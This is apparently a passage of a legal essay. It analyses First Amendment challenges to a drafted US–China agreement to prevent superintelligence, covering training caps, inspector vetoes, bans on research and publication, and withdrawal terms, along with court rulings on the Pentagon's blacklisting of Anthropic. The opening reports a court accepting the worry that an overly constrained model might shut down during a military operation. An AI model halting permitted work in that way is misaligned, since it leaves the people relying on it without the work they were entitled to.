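The D.C. Circuit reached a different result on 25 September, when it voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another statute. The majority rejected the retaliation claim and found it reasonable for Hegseth to worry that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November,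 according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Some people suspected that the June export order was also retaliation. Hegseth encouraged the suspicion the day after the letter by posting that every passing day proved his department had been right to expel Anthropic. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, denied any connection and said the aim was to keep people from getting a "cyber weapon". No court has considered the question, and Commerce lifted the order quickly, which makes retaliation somewhat harder to prove.

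A retaliation claim would help a laboratory that campaigned against an AI agreement and then received a letter like Lutnick's, because the laboratory would not have to persuade a judge that weights are speech. It would have to show that officials acted because of its criticism, and the officials could still win by proving that they would have restricted the model anyway. They would have good evidence of that if the restriction came from a rule that applied to every laboratory above the same threshold, rather than from a private letter to one outspoken company.

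## A draft superintelligence agreement tested against the case law

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has drafted an agreement that goes further than the imagined one, because it would stop laboratories from training the largest models at all. According to MIRI's *Summary*, building a superhuman AI with present methods would most likely lead to catastrophe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out fifteen articles under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to keep such an AI from being built, possibly for decades. They do not expect governments to sign soon and offer the text as an example for negotiators.

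### What the articles require

- **Training.** Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 computing operations, and further training of an existing model above 10^23. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the coalition's technical body must have access to all the training code and data. Smaller runs need no permission.
- **Chips.** Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to sit in a monitored facility.
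- **Research.** Article VIII restricts work on better methods for training general-purpose models, on training outside monitored facilities, and on better AI chips. The technical body sorts this work into "controlled" research, which governments monitor, and "prohibited" research, which they must prevent. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays free.
- **Publication.** Countries must not "assist, encourage, or share" prohibited research, and the listed ways of doing so include funding, hosting, teaching and publishing.
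- **Researchers.** Under Article IX each country needs an agency that penalises restricted research. Officials from the United States and China might also interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

The paragraph on publication, read literally, binds only governments, so it might stop the National Science Foundation from publishing a paper but require nothing of a private journal. But in their commentary, Scher and colleagues say each country should be responsible for preventing the listed activities, and they suggest that domestic efforts could start with the publication and funding of research. So a treaty partner would probably expect the United States to stop private publication too.

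No article expressly bans releasing weights. A developer could apparently publish a model that the inspectors had approved, or one that it trained before the agreement began. According to the commentary, nobody can stop people from using large models that are already public, but the limit on further training is meant to keep those models from becoming much more capable.

Constitutional limits appear only in the commentary, which calls the born-secret rule for nuclear data a matter of "unresolved constitutionality", cites the *Progressive* case in a footnote, and mentions that the government could take over chips if it paid their owners. The agreement has no provision for reservations and no clause that defers to national constitutions. This limited treatment is a little surprising, because Aaron Scher had published a long analysis of the First Amendment with Alex Mark two months earlier.

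The commentary also suggests that the United States could contain restricted research through existing law, including export controls and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. That act lets officials impose secrecy on patent applications, so a researcher who wants to publish can avoid it by not applying for a patent. Congress would need to pass new legislation, and the tests below assume that it has passed a statute to carry out each duty.

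### The cap on training

The likely challenger is a laboratory that wants to train a model with more than 10^24 operations. That would include most serious developers, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about three times that many to train.

Government lawyers would argue that the First Amendment does not apply, because the statute limits what a company does with its machines. They could cite *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which the Supreme Court let New York close an adult bookshop that people were using for prostitution. The closure stopped the sale of books, but the Court saw no need for First Amendment scrutiny, because the law was not about books.

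*Arcara* left an exception for laws that single out people engaged in expression, such as the special tax on newsprint and ink in *Minneapolis Star*. The laboratory would argue that the cap is an extreme version of that tax. The cap covers every kind of model, but it would mostly affect language models because they are the largest. A judge could avoid deciding who is right by assuming that the First Amendment applies and upholding the cap under intermediate scrutiny.

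Some evidence in the commentary would help the laboratory. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows at what scale training would become dangerous. They set the cap below the level at which they expect danger, to leave room for better algorithms. They count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded the cap by mid-2025. Intermediate scrutiny allows a margin of safety if the danger is real, but strict scrutiny might not.

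Mark and Scher warn that an outright moratorium on AI development would come close to a classic prior restraint if the First Amendment protects AI. Their warning seems too pessimistic about a criminal cap, which forbids making a large model but does not require anyone to submit speech for approval. The government would very probably win a challenge to the cap.

### Approval by American and Chinese inspectors

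The rule for medium-sized runs is much harder to defend under the First Amendment, even though it restricts less. Either inspector "may withhold approval or require modifications", and the article does not limit the reasons, set a deadline or provide for an appeal. The inspectors must check that the developer uses only techniques on an approved list, but nothing limits them to that check.

If a Chinese inspector objected to an American model because its training data included accounts of the Tiananmen Square massacre, the draft's wording would require the developer to remove those accounts or abandon the training run. The argument that a laboratory acts like an editor when it chooses training texts is open to doubt in general, but it would be strongest here because an official would be rejecting particular texts.

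The government could argue that the First Amendment does not restrain Chinese officials. But an American statute would make the inspector's refusal binding on an American company, and Congress cannot give a foreign official a power over speech that it could not give an American official. A court would probably strike down the rule as written or read it to allow refusals only on technical grounds.

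### A ban on releasing weights

If negotiators added a ban on open release, it would mainly affect models that laboratories had trained before the agreement and kept private. A laboratory that wanted to release such a model would bring the First Amendment challenge, perhaps joined by researchers who wanted to study it.

Courts have not settled whether model weights are speech. If they are, a rule based on training computation would probably face intermediate scrutiny. The government would argue that publishing a leading private model could quickly defeat the agreement, because anyone could download it and the draft requires no permission for further training that uses fewer than 10^22 operations. The laboratory would reply that many models above the cap are already on the internet and that the draft leaves them there.

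That reply works well against a ban on models no better than those already public, but it is weak when a model is far ahead of them. A ban limited to models more capable than any public one would therefore be easier to defend, and the abandoned 2025 export rule drew a similar line. The government would have somewhat better than even odds of defending such a ban, but the outcome is less certain for this clause than for any other, because it depends on a question no appeals court has answered.

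### A ban on doing the research

The Supreme Court has never held that the First Amendment protects scientific experiments as such. Congress can forbid a chemist to make nerve gas, even for research, because the ban restricts conduct whose harm does not depend on telling anyone. A ban on publishing the recipe targets communication itself. This is the main reason courts may treat doing research and publishing it differently.

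The distinction is harder to apply to AI. A researcher may think of a better training method at a whiteboard, explain it to two colleagues and write forty lines of code before using any chips. Running the experiment is conduct, but the earlier steps are thought, conversation and writing, and a law against them would restrict speech even if nobody published anything. The problem is implicit in Article IX, which requires secure arrangements for reporting "inadvertent discoveries".

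A typical challenger would be a company researcher who wanted to test a new method on permitted hardware, and the researcher's best argument might be vagueness. In *Forbes v. Napolitano* (2000), the Ninth Circuit considered an Arizona law that made "experimentation" on tissue from aborted fetuses a crime, with an exception for routine pathological examinations. The court struck the law down because doctors could not tell which procedures it covered. That decision binds federal courts in California, where the hypothetical laboratory is.

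Article VIII has a similar defect. It restricts improvements that would "significantly increase" a model's capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computation needed to reach it. Researchers often cannot know whether an idea will do either until they test it. Article II adds that any unauthorised development above the training limits "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence. Congress could not put that presumption into a criminal statute, because the Supreme Court held in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) that a judge may not tell jurors to presume intent.

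The government would probably win a First Amendment challenge if Congress banned defined experiments, such as training runs above a stated size that test new methods, but it would probably lose if Congress copied the draft's wording and prosecutors charged someone for working out a theory.

Even a valid ban on doing the research would not settle who may publish the results. A journalist who received a paper from an illegal AI project could rely on *Bartnicki*, where the Court protected the disclosure of an illegally recorded phone call by people who had no part in recording it. But the Court relied heavily on the call's public importance, and a court might not see the same importance in a new optimisation algorithm.

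### A ban on publishing it

The ideal challenger here is a professor who takes no government money, has no large cluster and has worked out a more efficient training method on paper. A court order blocking publication would have to meet something like Justice Stewart's test of direct, immediate and irreparable harm. A criminal statute against publishing it would face strict scrutiny.

The government would argue that a fixed cap on training computation would gradually become ineffective if researchers kept publishing more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. They also cite an estimate that the transformer architecture, which underlies today's language models, reduced it about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of progress. Once a method is published, developers anywhere can use it,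 including those in countries outside the agreement.

This is a serious argument for restricting the field, but it is weak when applied to a particular paper. The yearly trend is the sum of many small improvements, and a court would ask what harm this author's improvement would do. Someone would still have to obtain the chips and evade the monitors to use it, so very few papers could meet Stewart's test.

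The other verbs in the paragraph would raise First Amendment problems if Congress copied them. "Encourage" could cover an essay arguing that superintelligence would be good, and "teaching" could cover a graduate seminar. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a law against encouraging illegal immigration by reading it to cover only deliberate solicitation or assistance, and it would probably read "encourage" the same way here. "Hosting" could make a preprint server liable for every paper on it, although the Court held in *Smith v. California* (1959) that a state may not convict a bookseller who does not know what is in the books.

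The government would have a better chance of restricting papers on training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the computation limits, which the draft covers separately, because such papers are closer to instructions for breaking a law. But methods for training across many small clusters also have legitimate uses, such as letting universities pool their chips. A broad ban on publication would almost certainly fail, but a narrow one aimed at people who intend to help others evade the limits might survive.

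The interviews in Article IX would raise a related problem if they were compulsory. In *Sweezy v. New Hampshire* (1957), the Supreme Court reversed the contempt conviction of a Marxist economist who had refused to answer the state attorney general's questions about a university lecture he had given. A judge would be at least as sympathetic to an American researcher whom Congress required to answer a Chinese official's questions about unpublished ideas. Voluntary interviews would avoid the problem but reveal less.

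### Controlling chips instead of ideas

The safest change would be to drop the restrictions on research and publication and keep the limits on chips and training. A rule that large clusters must be kept in monitored buildings applies to hardware, regardless of what its owner wants to say. It would raise other constitutional questions, about searches and compensation, but governments have long experience inspecting dangerous industries.

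The problem would grow over time. By the draft's figures, 16 H100 chips, the most that anyone could keep unmonitored, would take about two years to reach the 10^24 limit. If the computation needed for a given result kept falling threefold a year, the same chips could match that result in under three months two years into the agreement, and in nine days after four years. Progress might slow if nobody could run large experiments, but the coalition would still have to keep lowering the limits until they reached ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

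Other advocates of an agreement accept some continued AI progress. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a limit on training computation and acknowledges that models would keep improving under it through better data and algorithms. Such an agreement would slow AI development without stopping it and would raise far fewer First Amendment problems.

Chip controls might also have to cover the use of existing models. The draft mostly does not restrict such use because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that existing models could contribute much to building superintelligence. The encryption weaknesses that researchers found in 2026 while testing unreleased models make that assumption doubtful. A rule about what people may ask a model would be a harder case than the training cap, because it would restrict the questions themselves.

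### A licence with deadlines and a judge

Mark and Scher examine what they call approval regulation, in which a developer must show that a model is safe before training it, releasing its weights or offering remote access. They draw on the examples of agencies that certify aircraft, approve drugs and license nuclear reactors. A statute of this kind could replace the draft's unlimited veto with published standards, a deadline and judicial review of refusals.

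They also worry that rulemaking is too slow. Before an agency can issue an important new rule, the White House may review it twice, for up to 90 days each time, and the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment. By their count, getting approval to send companies a new set of questions can take another 208 days. They want Congress to waive much of this. An agreement would help because federal law already exempts rules that concern foreign affairs from public comment. But a standard that officials can change quickly is less likely to be clear, and clear standards are among the safeguards courts look for.

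If officials miss the deadline for deciding on a training run, they can still stop the run later, but they cannot get model weights back once the developer has posted them. Congress could therefore give officials longer to decide on a release than on a training run, and a judge would have good reason to accept the difference.

Other countries would object more to court review than to the deadline. Under the draft, each of the two leading governments can block any medium-sized run in the other's territory. With court review, an American judge could approve a run that China had refused. If the statute let judges review only the American inspector's decision, China would keep its veto, and the developer would have no remedy against China's inspector, the more worrying of the two. A compromise might let China's inspector refuse a run only on listed technical grounds and let an American court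 check whether one of them applied.

### Narrower definitions

Congress could replace phrases like "dramatically reduce" with a list of specific techniques and measurable thresholds. Researchers would know what the law forbids, and a court could see how each item relates to the danger.

A precise list would soon be out of date, and it would reveal which techniques the governments consider most promising. Scher and colleagues keep their wording broad partly because a ban on machine learning alone might push researchers towards other routes to superintelligence, such as systems modelled on the brain. They concede that their definition of AI may be too broad, since it could cover a spellchecker.

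The draft lets the head of the technical body change which research is restricted immediately, for up to thirty days, before the United States and China have to agree. An American court probably would not enforce such a change directly. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the D.C. Circuit held that decisions countries made under an existing ozone treaty were not law that American judges could enforce, partly because it doubted that Congress could delegate lawmaking to an international body. An American agency would have to adopt and publish each change before the government could prosecute anyone for violating it. Until then, research already illegal in China would remain legal in the United States.

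### Promises of secrecy

The government can restrict much more speech when the speaker has agreed to the restriction. The main authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, lost the profits from his book because he published it without submitting it for review as he had promised. The Court treated his promise as part of a relationship of trust.

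Middle Tennessee State University's *Snepp v. United States (1980)* says the case established that such employment agreements are constitutional. That is correct for intelligence officers, but the Court decided the case without hearing argument, and its First Amendment reasoning takes up one footnote. Three Justices dissented. The majority stressed that Snepp had signed voluntarily, that he had access to secret sources, and that foreign intelligence services had complained about leaks. It also described the review as limited. If the CIA and an author could not agree, the agency would have to seek an injunction.

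Before *Snepp*, the Fourth Circuit had already worked out some of the details in *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), which also involved a former CIA officer who had signed a secrecy agreement. The court let the agency block only classified information that was not already public, and gave it 30 days to respond to a manuscript. It put the burden of going to court on the author, unlike the later footnote in *Snepp*. In 2021 the same court upheld the current review system in *Edgar v. Haines*.

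The government could easily defend similar promises from AI researchers who see classified test results, but it would be harder to extend them to a laboratory's own discoveries, because Snepp learned his secrets from the government. When the National Institutes of Health offered Stanford University a contract for research on an artificial heart device, it insisted on approving any publication of preliminary results. Stanford sued, and in 1991 a federal judge in Washington held that the condition violated the First Amendment. The government could not use a small contract to control everything a laboratory publishes, and a funding condition would be safer if it covered only the funded project, specified the dangerous results and set a short deadline.

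Secrecy promises might still cover many of the people whose work matters most. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that only hundreds are critical to the most advanced models. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and most have made no such promise to the government. A company could also refuse the money. And the remedy in *Snepp*, which was to take the profits, would hardly deter someone who posts a paper for free. Treaty partners would see a rule that bound American researchers only if they had signed a secrecy agreement, while China could apply its own ban to everyone.

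### An exception for national constitutions

The United States could ask for a clause saying that each country will restrict research and publication only as far as its constitution allows. The other parties would accept this clause in advance and could use it themselves, unlike the free-speech reservations that the United States has attached to human rights treaties. One precedent is the 1988 United Nations convention on drug trafficking, which requires countries to punish public incitement to drug offences "subject to" their constitutional principles. The draft copies surprise inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but omits that convention's allowance for constitutional limits on searches.

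The clause would keep the United States out of breach if its courts struck down a publication ban. Without it, such a ruling could expose the country to Article XII, which lets countries respond to credible evidence of work towards superintelligence that violates the agreement, including its research rules. Sanctions should normally come first, but the agreement also permits cyberattacks and military strikes on AI facilities, and the other parties promise not to treat these as aggression. If an American court upheld a laboratory's right to continue its research, another country could still claim a right under the agreement to sabotage that research.

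Other parties would have good reason to distrust an American exception, because American judges could release American laboratories from the research rules at any time. China could also invoke the clause, since article 47 of its constitution guarantees citizens the freedom to do scientific research. Chinese courts are unlikely to enforce that guarantee against the government, so the Chinese government could decide for itself when its constitution prevented it from complying, while the US government would have to accept its courts' rulings.

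The negotiators could reduce this drawback by having the limits on a country's chips and training runs tighten automatically if its courts blocked a research rule. That would replace a restriction that American courts would probably reject with one they would probably uphold. American companies would dislike it, since a professor's successful lawsuit could force them to shrink their data centres. But China would get a more reliable commitment than one that American courts might strike down under the First Amendment.

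### Duration and withdrawal

If a court struck down an important duty, the United States might prefer to leave the agreement, but the draft makes leaving very hard. A country may withdraw when extraordinary events threaten its "supreme interests", but it must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A government facing that choice would probably stay and try to excuse the breach.

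Finke recommends easier terms, with an initial period of five years, a possible two-year extension, and withdrawal after extraordinary events on four months' notice. The notice period matches the fastest construction time for a leading data centre, so that members could respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up. Finke uses "reservation provisions" to mean any later modification of a treaty, and does not propose an exception for constitutional rights. It is also unclear whether a court ruling would count as an extraordinary event, so a careful American negotiator would have the text state that it does.

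A five-year term would help the government in court, because judges accept temporary restrictions more readily than permanent ones. If Congress gave the statute the same end date, it would also have to review the evidence again before renewing it. But laboratories could spend the fifth year preparing to resume, as Finke acknowledges. Scher and colleagues chose an unlimited duration because they think the technical work of making superintelligence safe could take decades.
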